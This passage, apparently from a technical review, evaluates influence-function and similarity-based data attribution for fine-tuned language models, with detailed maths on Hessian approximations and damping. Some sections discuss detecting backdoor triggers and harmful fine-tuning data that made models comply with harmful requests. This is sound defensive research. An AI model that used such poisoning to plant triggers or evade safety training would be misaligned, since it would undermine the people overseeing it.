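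They show one case in detail, a query for step-by-step instructions for insider trading. DataInf's top-ranked example is about recycling paper, and LiSSA and the dot product both rank an explanation of linear regression first. RepSim's top-ranked example is a request for step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity, which is about crime but also begins with nearly the same words as the query.

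If the right group has $c$ training examples, *coverage* is the share of the $c$ top-ranked examples that belong to that group.

| Coverage (%) | Random ranking | Llama2, gradient-based | Llama2, RepSim | Mistral, gradient-based | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 50 | 58.8–65.5 | 97.9 | 42.5–52.1 | 98.4 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 25 | 24.0–33.8 | 49.7 | 26.9–28.2 | 47.9 |
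| Harmful data, 8% | 8 | 13.4–14.3 | 51.3 | 10.1–10.8 | 16.1 |
| Emotion | 20 | 23.3–27.5 | 48.0 | 25.1–26.1 | 72.9 |
| Grammars | 10 | 12.6–24.4 | 98.3 | 21.1–28.2 | 98.8 |
| MathQA | 10 | 85.1–85.2 | 100 | 68.0–74.9 | 100 |
| One trigger | 50 | 73.0–76.0 | 99.9 | 73.2–78.9 | 98.3 |
| Three triggers | 25 | 21.4–35.4 | 99.1 | 27.6–28.3 | 94.6 |
| Five triggers | 17 | 24.8–26.9 | 91.3 | 18.4–19.3 | 88.9 |

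By this measure, the gradient-based scores were already weak in the balanced mixture, where their accuracy looked excellent. On Mistral, they found about as many harmful examples as a random ranking would. RepSim's lead also shrinks in some settings. With 8% harmful data on Mistral, it ranks a harmful example first for 96% of queries, but its top 20 contain only about three of the 20 harmful examples on average, compared with about two for the gradient-based scores and 1.6 for a random ranking. Using any of these methods to delete the harmful data would miss most of it.

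The backdoor results are harder to interpret because every trigger leads to the same kind of harmful answer. A score that perfectly separated triggered examples from untriggered ones but couldn't tell the triggers apart would be about 33% accurate with three triggers and 20% with five, which is close to many of the values in the first table. Such a score might still be right about the effect on the loss, since an example with a different trigger also teaches the model to comply. But a random ranking would do only slightly worse, so we can't tell from the two metrics whether the real scores are more like this one or more like a random ranking. Counting how often the top example had a different trigger, and how often it had none, would distinguish the two cases.

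### Whether the labels mark the influential examples

For the harmful-data task, retraining supports the labels at the group level, since the harmful examples together clearly caused the behaviour. Llama2 complied with 0.24% of the held-out harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture with 20 harmful examples. Mistral's figures are almost the same.

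This doesn't show that each harmful example has a larger individual effect than each benign one. The 20 harmful examples may be largely interchangeable, like documents that repeat the same fact, and a benign example may also affect the query's loss, for instance by teaching the model to write numbered lists. Li and colleagues did not retrain without the recycling example to measure its effect.

The sign of the scores also matters. Li and colleagues treat a larger *absolute* score as a sign of more influence. If their rankings follow that rule, an example that makes the harmful answer less likely can rank first, and it counts as an error in the test even when its score is correct.

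In the category task, the labels are based only on intuition, because Li and colleagues did not test them by removing a category and retraining. The labels also favour RepSim, which looks for similar texts. Li and colleagues report that RepSim performed well throughout fine-tuning, as one would expect if it mostly recognizes the type of text. They did not report RepSim's results on the original chat models or include BM25, so we can't tell how much of RepSim's success depends on what the models learned in fine-tuning.

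Still, a bias in favour of RepSim doesn't explain why the gradient-based scores do so badly in absolute terms. On Grammars, 90 of the 900 training examples demonstrate the query's own transformation. A working score should place many of them near the top, unless training on the right transformation lowers the query's loss hardly more than training on the wrong one, which seems unlikely. On Llama2, the dot product's coverage is 12.6%, barely above the 10% of a random ranking.

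Li and colleagues ran one test that involved retraining. For each method, they collected the top-ranked training examples across all the queries, fine-tuned a new model on them, and measured its accuracy on the same task. On Emotion and Grammars, models trained on RepSim's subsets were more accurate than models trained on subsets selected by the gradient-based scores. On MathQA, every method's subset produced a model about as accurate as one trained on the full training set.

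Comparing the four methods' subsets with the full data gives useful evidence about data selection but only indirect evidence about attribution. A model trained on a subset needs examples from all the categories. If a gradient-based score picks the same few examples for many queries, the subset may be small or leave categories out, and the new model will do badly even if the chosen examples were influential in the original run. A random subset of the same size and a limit on repeated choices would have helped to separate these effects.

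### Tests with other results

The MathQA results show that gradient-based scores can find a category in a 7-billion-parameter LoRA model. MathQA's categories are unusually easy to find, since the problems in each one share a template and differ mainly in their numbers. The questions and the explanations in the answers repeat the same words, so their gradients are probably very similar. Kwon and colleagues had earlier used MathQA to support DataInf. Li and colleagues attribute DataInf's success there to matching gradients rather than to treating the Hessian accurately, and the dot product's 98% accuracy on Llama2 fits that view.

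*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, tested attribution methods on three applications: choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased data, and tracing facts to documents. No method was consistently best. RepSim was a baseline in all three applications, but it did not come first throughout, as it had in Li and colleagues' tests. In some applications, a language model used as a classifier matched or beat the attribution methods without estimating influence.

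Jiao and colleagues' filtering test is much like Li and colleagues' first task, but with a far smaller share of harmful data. The training set has 10,000 benign conversations and fewer than 100 unsafe examples. Jiao and colleagues confirmed that adding the unsafe examples makes models behave less safely. They then added examples that resemble the unsafe ones but contain safe answers, such as refusals of toxic requests, and the attribution methods did substantially worse.

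That drop is more worrying than a failure to separate two triggers. Training on refusals should make unsafe answers less likely, so a working signed influence score should rank refusals near the bottom. If they rank near the top, the score probably reflects the topic and style of the request rather than whether the example makes unsafe answers more or less likely. The drop also implies that the methods did a good deal better without the look-alikes, even though under 1% of the data was unsafe, so rarity alone can't explain the collapse on Llama2. The results may differ because Jiao and colleagues score each training example against a whole set of unsafe references, while Li and colleagues use one query at a time, which is noisier.

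In the fact-tracing test, Jiao and colleagues paraphrased the text to reduce the words that queries share with their supporting documents, because earlier tests had favoured BM25 by rewarding word overlap. They also report that results can depend on such design choices, so a method's rank in one version of a test is limited evidence of how it would do in another.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-Guide*, also found that standard influence functions are ineffective at finding harmful training records. They adapted the method to find and suppress harmful tokens.

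### GPT-2 checked by retraining

Experiments with GPT-2 on WikiText-2 come closer to testing what influence functions estimate. They compare the scores with the losses of retrained models on held-out Wikipedia text, without using labelled groups.

Heo and colleagues used this setup to test uncompressed EK-FAC, the cruder K-FAC, and the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint, along with several compressed scores. They computed an LDS from 100 random halves of the training data. For a removal test, they added up each training passage's scores over 50 validation passages. They then removed between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring training passages, retrained with five seeds, and measured the rise in *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on the same validation passages. As a control, they removed random training passages.

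EK-FAC did best of the methods that could be run on models with billions of parameters. Across 28 configurations, those whose 20 top-ranked examples more closely matched EK-FAC's tended to have a higher LDS (rank correlation 0.95). This correlation may mainly reflect how much information each compression loses, since 25 of the 28 configurations are compressed scores, though it is also what we would expect if EK-FAC captures a real effect of training data.

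Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC, where the ceiling is about 0.96. Suppose someone uses the scores to guess which of two random halves of the training data will give the lower loss on a query. If predictions and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.46 corresponds to guessing correctly about 66% of the time. A method that reached the ceiling would be right about 91% of the time, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

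Neither Heo and colleagues nor Vary and colleagues included RepSim or BM25, so these experiments can't show whether RepSim's advantage on labelled groups holds when the target is a retrained model's loss.

### How far influence and similarity rankings agree

Another way to study the gap is to compare the rankings with each other. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents with BM25 and with EK-FAC for each of 100 prompts, using six pretrained models. For OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents.

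The two rankings shared only 11% of their top 100 documents, though unrelated rankings would share 0.1%. They agreed almost completely for some prompts and not at all for others. When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with plain gradients, the overlap fell to 1%.

The agreement was also uneven, with 34% of BM25's top 100 documents appearing in EK-FAC's top 1,000 and 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 appearing in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to make a shortlist and EK-FAC to reorder it. That would save a lot of computation, since scoring all 100,000 documents for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 GPUs. But the shortlist would leave out many documents that EK-FAC ranks highly, and only retraining could show whether these omissions matter. The models in this study were also pretrained rather than fine-tuned, so the percentages may not apply to fine-tuned models.

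The agreement looks weaker on fine-tuned models. Schoenegger and Roth trained 35 LoRA models, one for each combination of seven base models and five datasets, and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents per model. The rank correlation between gradient-based scores and text-embedding similarity (closeness under a separate model trained to represent meaning) was negligible. But most random documents have little to do with the query, so this correlation largely reflects how the methods order examples that hardly matter. Anders and colleagues looked at the highest-ranked examples, where one would expect more agreement.

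Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, predicting from one method's scores which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type, such as two gradient-based scores. Between types, it exceeded 65% only when one method used word overlap and the other used text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement in this test may explain why different types of methods often do equally well in applications. But agreement between gradient-based scores and RepSim was 65% or less, which seems too weak to explain much.

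When two methods disagree this much, at most one can estimate any particular effect well. The disagreement alone doesn't show which one, and both estimates could be poor.

### Where the gap is large

The gap is largest when the tester compares gradient-based scores with RepSim on finding the single most relevant example from a labelled group. On Grammars and on the 8% harmful mixture, the best gradient-based accuracy is between 46 and 90 percentage points behind. On MathQA, accuracy differs by only 1 to 4 points, though coverage is still 15 to 25 points lower. Compared with a random ranking, the gradient-based scores usually retain some information, but not enough to be useful for finding a particular source.

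When the target is the loss after retraining, the best available evidence shows a moderate gap. That evidence comes from GPT-2, a much smaller model, with EK-FAC computed for full weight matrices. Li and colleagues used LoRA, other approximations and a different target, so any of these could account for part of the difference in results. An experiment could hold the model and data fixed by retraining a LoRA model on random halves of Grammars and computing the LDS of DataInf, EK-FAC and RepSim. If DataInf predicted the retrained losses well but still missed the categories, the gap would be mostly due to the labels. If it failed at both, the problem would be in the score itself.

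Li and colleagues blame the score, and point to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and parameter changes that don't track behaviour.

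## Testing whether the inverse Hessian is to blame

Errors in the inverse Hessian are the easiest to test of the three causes that Li and colleagues propose. A tester can change how the inverse Hessian is approximated while keeping the model, training data and queries fixed. If the ranking becomes more accurate as the approximation improves, the approximation was part of the problem.

### Where approximation error enters

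Most large-scale methods begin by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. The exact Hessian is $H=G+R$, where the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The remainder $R$ multiplies the gradient of the loss at each output by the second derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, point out that $R$ vanishes when the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, because the gradients at the outputs are then close to zero. A model fine-tuned for many epochs on a few hundred examples may get near that point. Ordinary text usually allows several plausible next words, so $R$ may remain substantial there.

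For the cross-entropy loss, $G$ equals the *Fisher matrix*. DataInf builds the *empirical Fisher matrix* from the training gradients, and this matrix can differ from $G$.

Splitting the matrix by layer sets every entry that links two layers to zero. If two layers affect the outputs in exactly the same way, the curvature along their joint direction is twice the curvature of either layer alone. The split matrix omits this extra curvature, so it overstates how far the parameters can move in that direction by up to a factor of two.

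Kronecker factoring adds an error within each layer. At a single token, the gradient of a weight is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC averages the squares of these two quantities separately and multiplies the averages, which is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose an input and an output gradient are both 1 on the same 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The true curvature for the weight between them is 0.1, but K-FAC gives $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, so its undamped inverse is ten times too large. EK-FAC re-estimates the curvature and recovers the 0.1, but it can't correct the directions it takes from K-FAC.

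Compression discards part of every gradient. Iterative solvers add further error if the user stops them early, and Hong and colleagues note that these solvers often need thousands of steps. The user also has to choose the damping $\lambda$, and Li and colleagues base their argument on this choice.

### The low-rank argument

Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model tends to have low rank, meaning that the loss has no curvature in most directions. Their theorem states that when the rank is far below the number of parameters, the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, with

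$$\left\|(H+\lambda I)^{-1}-\frac1\lambda I\right\|\approx\frac{\|H\|}{\lambda^2}.$$

Here $\|H\|$ is the largest curvature in any direction. If the damped inverse were $I/\lambda$, influence scores would give the same ranking as the dot product. To illustrate the theorem, Li and colleagues simulated random matrices with 128, 512 and 2,048 rows and a damping of 0.1. The damped inverse looked more like an identity matrix as the size grew. They did not measure the Hessian of a language model.

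The proof expands the inverse as a series,

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac{H}{\lambda}+\frac{H^2}{\lambda^2}-\cdots\right),$$

and keeps the first two terms. This series converges only if the largest curvature is below $\lambda$, and a low rank doesn't guarantee that. A matrix can have rank one and a curvature of 10 in its single curved direction. With $\lambda=0.1$, successive terms in that direction are 1, −100, 10,000 and so on.

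The exact error is easy to find. In a direction with curvature $h\ge 0$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$, so replacing it with $1/\lambda$ causes an error of

$$\frac1\lambda-\frac1{h+\lambda}=\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac{h}{h+\lambda}.$$

The error is small relative to $1/\lambda$ only when $h$ is well below $\lambda$. For $h=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the error is 9.9, or 99% of $1/\lambda$. Li and colleagues' formula gives 1,000 for the same values.

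An error of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.001, and the damping is 0.1. The damped inverse has entries of $1/10.1=0.099$ and $1/0.101=9.90$. For a query gradient of $(1,0.2)$, the dot product is 1 with a training gradient of $(1,0)$ and 0.2 with one of $(0,1)$. With the inverse, the scores are 0.099 and 1.98, so the second example ranks first.

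The condition $\|H\|<\lambda$ also fails under a common choice of damping, which sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature. Kwon and colleagues' setting amounts to this for each layer of DataInf's matrix, and Heo and colleagues use the same fraction of the average EK-FAC curvature. The largest curvature is at least the average, so it is at least ten times $\lambda$. If the matrix has such low rank that only 1% of directions have any curvature, the average among those directions is 1,000 times $\lambda$.

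It is still true that a low-rank matrix has many flat directions, and that the damped inverse is exactly $1/\lambda$ in each of them. But these directions contribute nothing to the scores. For the empirical Fisher matrix, the curvature along a unit vector $v$ is

$$v^\top F v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i^\top v)^2,$$

which is zero only if every training gradient is zero along $v$. More generally, the mean squared size of the training gradients in a direction equals the curvature there. Training gradients therefore lie mostly in the high-curvature directions, exactly where the approximation by $I/\lambda$ is worst.

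This also means the two-direction example exaggerates how often rankings reverse. A typical training gradient has a size of only $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.03$ in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, so a gradient of $(0,1)$ would be very unusual. The inverse matters more for how the score weighs the curved directions against each other. Suppose their curvatures are 10 and 1, the damping is 0.1, and the query and training gradients vary independently with mean squares equal to these curvatures. The first direction then accounts for 99% of the variance in the dot products but only 54% of the variance in the influence scores, so the two rankings can easily disagree.

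### Why LiSSA and the dot product agree

Li and colleagues observe that scores perform similarly with and without a Hessian, and take this as support for their theorem. The observation is correct for LiSSA, whose accuracy on Mistral is within 0.1 percentage points of the dot product's in all nine tests. The two also mostly match on Llama2.

However, they ran LiSSA for only ten iterations. In a direction where the curvature, after any scaling, is $a$, the update from the first section turns a query gradient of 1 into

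$$\frac{1-(1-a)^{11}}{a}$$

after ten iterations. The correct value is $1/a$.

| Curvature $a$ | Correct value | LiSSA after 10 iterations | Share of the equation left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10.5 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.9 | 99% |

LiSSA multiplies directions with a curvature of 0.01 or less by almost the same number, about 11. If most of the scaled curvatures in Li and colleagues' models were this small, LiSSA would have returned nearly the same ranking as the dot product, even if the exact inverse would have given a very different one. One can check for this without retraining by multiplying LiSSA's output by $H+\lambda I$ and comparing the result with the query gradient, but Li and colleagues don't report this check.

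DataInf's results don't fit the theorem nearly as well. On Grammars, its accuracy is 39% on Llama2, compared with 14% for the dot product, but on Mistral its accuracy is 32%, compared with 54% for the dot product. Across 18 tests, nine on each model, DataInf is more accurate than the dot product in half and less accurate in the other half, with differences of up to 27.5 points. If the inverse were the same constant multiple of the identity in every layer, the two methods would have the same accuracy in every test.

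These differences don't show that DataInf's curvature is accurate. Averaging the inverses of the single-example matrices gives

$$\frac1\lambda\left(I-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\right),$$

so each example can reduce the weight of its own gradient's direction by at most a fraction $1/n$. Take a LoRA matrix with 16,384 entries, as in Li and colleagues' rank-4 Llama2 models, and 900 training examples whose gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. Under the recommended damping, the exact inverse would reduce the weight of each gradient's direction by a factor of about 183. DataInf would reduce it by about 0.1%. The approximation is better when gradients overlap, as real ones do, but it can still leave the matrix for a layer much closer to the identity than it should be.

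The difference between DataInf and the dot product may therefore come largely from how they weight the layers. DataInf uses a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, and dividing by it gives more weight to layers with small gradients. A simple control would be to divide each layer's dot product by DataInf's $\lambda$ for that layer and add up the results. If this reproduced DataInf's ranking, the accuracy gains and losses would be little evidence about curvature within layers.

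### Comparisons with better curvature

Hong and colleagues tested each approximation on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and measured the LDS with 100 random subsets and 50 seeds per subset. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the layer-split matrix, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The methods ranked the same way on approximation error, which the researchers measured by multiplying each approximate inverse by the exact Hessian.

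The table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total fall in LDS for an eight-layer network. The negative value means LDS rose slightly at that step.

| Share of the total fall in LDS (%) | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| Splitting by layer | 13 | 26 | 47 |
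| Kronecker factoring, with EK-FAC's correction | −2 | 30 | 9 |
| Dropping the correction, which gives K-FAC | 18 | 24 | 39 |

These are shares of a total that changes with training, so 47% after 1,000 epochs may be a smaller loss than 13% after 10. Hong and colleagues found that the methods' LDS values moved closer together as the networks converged. They also conclude that K-FAC's curvature values cause most of the loss in influence quality, but these shares don't support that. Dropping the correction causes most of the matrix error after 10 and 100 epochs, but at most 39% of the fall in LDS in this table.

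The early-training column may matter most for language models, because developers often stop fine-tuning well before convergence. EK-FAC and DataInf both start from a Gauss–Newton or Fisher matrix, so factoring that matrix more accurately wouldn't recover this part of the loss. But a digit classifier trained for ten epochs from a random start is a poor stand-in for a pretrained network after three epochs of fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and ignored directions with curvature below 0.0001. Damping would probably reduce the differences between the methods, since it makes every inverse more like the identity.

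Heo and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment tests the question more directly, because its uncompressed EK-FAC, K-FAC and dot-product scores differ only in how they treat curvature. EK-FAC performed best, which contradicts the view that a damped Hessian makes no difference in fine-tuned language models, at least when fine-tuning updates full weight matrices.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared approximations on labelled sentences, using GPT-2 models pretrained from scratch. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, such as a reflexive ("the boy hurt himself"). They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so retraining supports these labels. They then scored each training sentence against a correct and an incorrect version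 of the query, subtracted the second score from the first, and checked whether the ten sentences with the largest differences contained the construction. They ran the same test on facts, counting a sentence as relevant if it mentioned both of the fact's entities.

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. On facts, the best method was TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of the training sentences and the queries. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Better curvature improved the ranking, but still at most 35% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both entities. For reflexives, the best gradient-based result was 30%, while a text search with BM25 got 100%.

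Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction, although it helped on the digits and on fine-tuned GPT-2. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and scaled every gradient to the same length, either of which could hide the benefit. They also trained with a single seed. For fine-tuning, they cite Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who found that EK-FAC and the identity matrix often do equally well. How much the correction helps seems to depend on the task, and we can't predict from the GPT-2 result alone what it would do for a LoRA chat model.

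### Compression error

In Heo and colleagues' experiment, a full GPT-2 gradient takes 162 MB, so storing one for every training example quickly becomes impractical. Their compression method projects each gradient onto the directions with the highest EK-FAC curvature, refines these directions with a principal component analysis of the training gradients, and stores only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer. With 96 KB per example, it had a higher LDS than any other compression method had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, less than 1/400 of the full gradient's size, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, so the compression reduced accuracy about as much as using K-FAC instead of EK-FAC.

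Compression can also ruin a ranking. Heo and colleagues applied one-bit storage to LoGra (initialized with principal components) and compared the scores with LoGra's own 16-bit scores at the same number of dimensions. With 96 KB per example, the two sets of scores had a median correlation of −0.36 over 481 queries. LoGra normally stores its coordinates at higher precision, so this isn't evidence against the method as people usually run it. But a poor result from heavily compressed scores is weak evidence about influence functions until the tester has compared those scores with uncompressed ones on a small sample.

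A more accurate curvature matrix doesn't always help when gradients are compressed. Heo and colleagues modified LoGra and another compression method, GraSS, to apply half of the EK-FAC correction (the inverse square root of the damped matrix) to each gradient before projecting it. On OLMo 2 7B, the original versions, which estimate curvature after projection, generally agreed better with uncompressed EK-FAC. Heo and colleagues suggest that estimating curvature after projection accounts for how the remaining coordinates vary together. This test measured agreement with EK-FAC rather than with retrained models.

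### Which layers to use and how to combine them

Li and colleagues combined the scores from all the LoRA layers. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested whether some layers give better scores on their own. They added label noise to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. For each group of layers, they scored the training examples with DataInf, the dot product and cosine similarity, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained. They repeated every configuration with ten seeds.

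On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers worked best. Models retrained on data selected using these layers were 10–15% more accurate than models retrained on data selected using the worst layers, usually the classification head. The best layers varied by model. On RoBERTa-Large, DataInf did best with the last quarter of the attention layers. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layers did better than removing examples at random, even though some combinations removed many mislabelled examples.

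The rule for combining scores also matters. In a sum or average, a layer with large gradients can outweigh all the others, and positive and negative scores can cancel. Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting rule in which, for each layer and validation example, the training example with the lowest score gets $k$ votes, the next gets $k-1$, and so on. On Mistral, voting improved the results for DataInf and the dot product on most datasets but made cosine similarity worse. With voting, the dot product on the classification head rose from 12th to first in their ranking of configurations. The head's scores evidently contained useful information that averaging obscured, so which layer is best depends on the combination rule.

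These results support reporting scores by layer, but they don't show that the inverse Hessian is at fault. The choice of layer also affects scores that use no Hessian, and restricting the score to certain layers changes the gradients as well as the curvature. The test is also easier than source tracing because it combines evidence from many validation examples to find mislabelled data, while Li and colleagues look for the source of one answer at a time.

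### Testing damping and curvature on your own model

The accuracy of a score can depend heavily on damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several methods on two image classifiers and on GPT-2, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. In one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with an iterative solver. As damping increased, the LDS often rose and then fell, and the best setting varied between models and datasets.

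Wang and colleagues also explain why TRAK's LDS can fall when the projection keeps more dimensions. With more dimensions, the curvature matrix is closer to having no inverse, so it needs more careful damping. Once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS. Comparing two methods at one fixed damping value can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Some methods are less sensitive to damping. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that K-FAC scores for image generators worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small damping, while TRAK and a variant of it often failed when the damping was too small. It would be useful to know whether K-FAC is as robust on fine-tuned language models.

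For a LoRA model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples or fewer, one can avoid most of the approximations. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of dot products between the training gradients, and let $k_q$ be the list of their dot products with the query gradient. The influence scores of all $n$ training examples, with the exact damped inverse of the empirical Fisher matrix, are then

$$s=n\,(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}k_q.$$

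This follows from a standard matrix identity and requires no splitting by layer, Kronecker factoring, compression or early stopping. With 900 examples and Li and colleagues' LoRA settings for Llama2, which give about 2.1 million trainable parameters, the gradients take up about 7.5 GB and $K$ has only 900 rows. The remaining approximations are the empirical Fisher matrix and the damping, and the damping also slightly changes what the score measures.

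A tester can use this as follows:

1. Compute $K$ and $k_q$ once, and find the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are the nonzero curvatures of the empirical Fisher matrix.
2. Vary $\lambda$ from well below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue to well above the largest. At the top of this range, the ranking is that of the plain dot product.
3. At each value, record the rank correlation with the dot product, the overlap of the top 20 examples, and the accuracy against an LDS or a planted source.
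4. Add the scores from DataInf, EK-FAC or whatever approximation is under test, with the same layers and gradient scaling.

If the ranking hardly changes with $\lambda$, this matrix can't explain the errors. If the ranking changes a lot but the accuracy stays low for every $\lambda$, the main cause is probably something else, although the missing part $R$ of the Hessian could still matter. If the accuracy is high for some $\lambda$ with the exact inverse but low for DataInf, DataInf's approximation is causing the errors. The tester should choose $\lambda$ on one set of queries and report the accuracy on another, because picking the best of many values makes even a useless score look a little better than it is.

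When retraining would take too much compute, Wang and colleagues' procedure can choose the damping without retraining, and they report that it works across several benchmarks. For datasets too large for the exact formula, comparing K-FAC with EK-FAC at several damping values is a rougher version of the same test.

### How much of the gap better curvature closes

The curvature corrections closed almost none of the gap in Li and colleagues' tests. The table shows each model's average accuracy over all nine tests, with the tasks weighted equally.

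| Average accuracy (%) | Llama2 | Mistral | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 45.6 | 52.4 | 49.0 |
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 47.5 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| DataInf | 52.7 | 44.4 | 48.6 |
| RepSim | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

LiSSA closed one percentage point of a 49-point gap, and DataInf widened it slightly. We can't infer from these figures what an accurate inverse would achieve, because ten iterations of LiSSA may give nearly the same results as the dot product, and DataInf can badly underestimate curvature. Running the exact formula on Grammars would show what an accurate inverse achieves for the empirical Fisher matrix, without any retraining.

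EK-FAC, the best scalable approximation, does help on GPT-2, but it closes at most about half of the gap between the dot product's LDS and the ceiling of about 0.96. Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC, which would close 48% of the gap if the dot product had an LDS of zero, and less if the dot product's LDS were positive. EK-FAC's own errors may explain some of the remaining gap, but no experiment described here has measured how much the exact Hessian would add on a language model.

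## Testing non-convexity and incomplete training

An exact Hessian does not make the influence formula reliable if the training loss has more than one minimum or training stopped before reaching one.

### Why the loss is not convex in the weights

Cross-entropy is convex in a network's output scores but not necessarily in its weights, because the network multiplies weights together to compute those scores. For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might give the correct answer a score of $ab$ and the only alternative a score of 0. Its loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-ab})$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, the score is 0 and the loss is 0.693, which is higher than at either end and so impossible for a convex function.

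At $(0,0)$, the curvature along the line between the two solutions is $-0.5$, which comes entirely from the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits. The small model has a direction of negative curvature at every point where one weight is zero. LoRA's correction $BA$ is the same kind of product, and LoRA training starts with one of the two matrices at zero.

### How damping can flip the sign of a score

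Suppose the curvature in some direction is $-0.05$. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse of the damped curvature is $1/(-0.05+0.1)=20$. With a damping of 0.04, it is $1/(-0.05+0.04)=-100$. If the query and a training example both have a gradient of 1 in this direction, lowering the damping changes the example's contribution from 20 to −100. The example now looks very harmful, even though a small training step on it would lower the query's loss.

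Removing the damping gives −20, which is also wrong. The influence formula tracks the point where the gradient is zero. In a direction of negative curvature, that point is a maximum of the loss, so training would move away from it.

The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids the problem. If $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss in those outputs, then for any direction $v$

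$$v^\top Gv=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (J_iv)^\top C_i\,(J_iv)\ge 0,$$

because a loss that is convex in the outputs can't have negative curvature there. After damping, the inverse in every direction lies between 0 and $1/\lambda$.

Sign flips of this kind can't explain Li and colleagues' poor results. The dot product uses no Hessian, and DataInf uses a matrix that can't have negative curvature. LiSSA can in principle go wrong, but ten iterations are too few for that to happen. With a steady curvature estimate of $-0.05$, its formula still gives a positive value, 14.2. Non-convexity could still hurt the scores by making the effect of retraining differ from the local effect they estimate.

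### Early evidence of fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested influence scores on image classifiers of increasing size. The scores were fairly accurate in small convolutional networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test image.

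In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause still unclear. They went back to models that satisfy the convexity assumption, then examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence scores. By then, another group had proposed that much of the disagreement was about what the scores were supposed to predict.

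### Five steps from retraining to a score

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between leave-one-out retraining and a computed influence score into five parts.

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point without the example (a cold start) and continuing from the trained model without it (a warm start).
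- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalizing the squared distance from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because training for longer changes the model even if nobody removes anything.
- Linearization error comes from using a first-order approximation to the effect of the change in weight.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian's product with a gradient only approximately.

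A two-parameter model shows how large the warm-start gap can be. Suppose any weights with $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ fit example A perfectly, and any with $\theta_1=2$ fit example B, both under squared error. Training on both from $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,0)$. Without B, gradient descent from the cold start $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, but gradient descent from the warm start $(2,0)$ stays there because the model already fits A. B's influence score at $(2,0)$ is also zero, which matches the warm-start result but misses the entire effect of retraining from $(0,0)$. For a fine-tuned language model, the cold start is the pretrained model.

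### The PBRF

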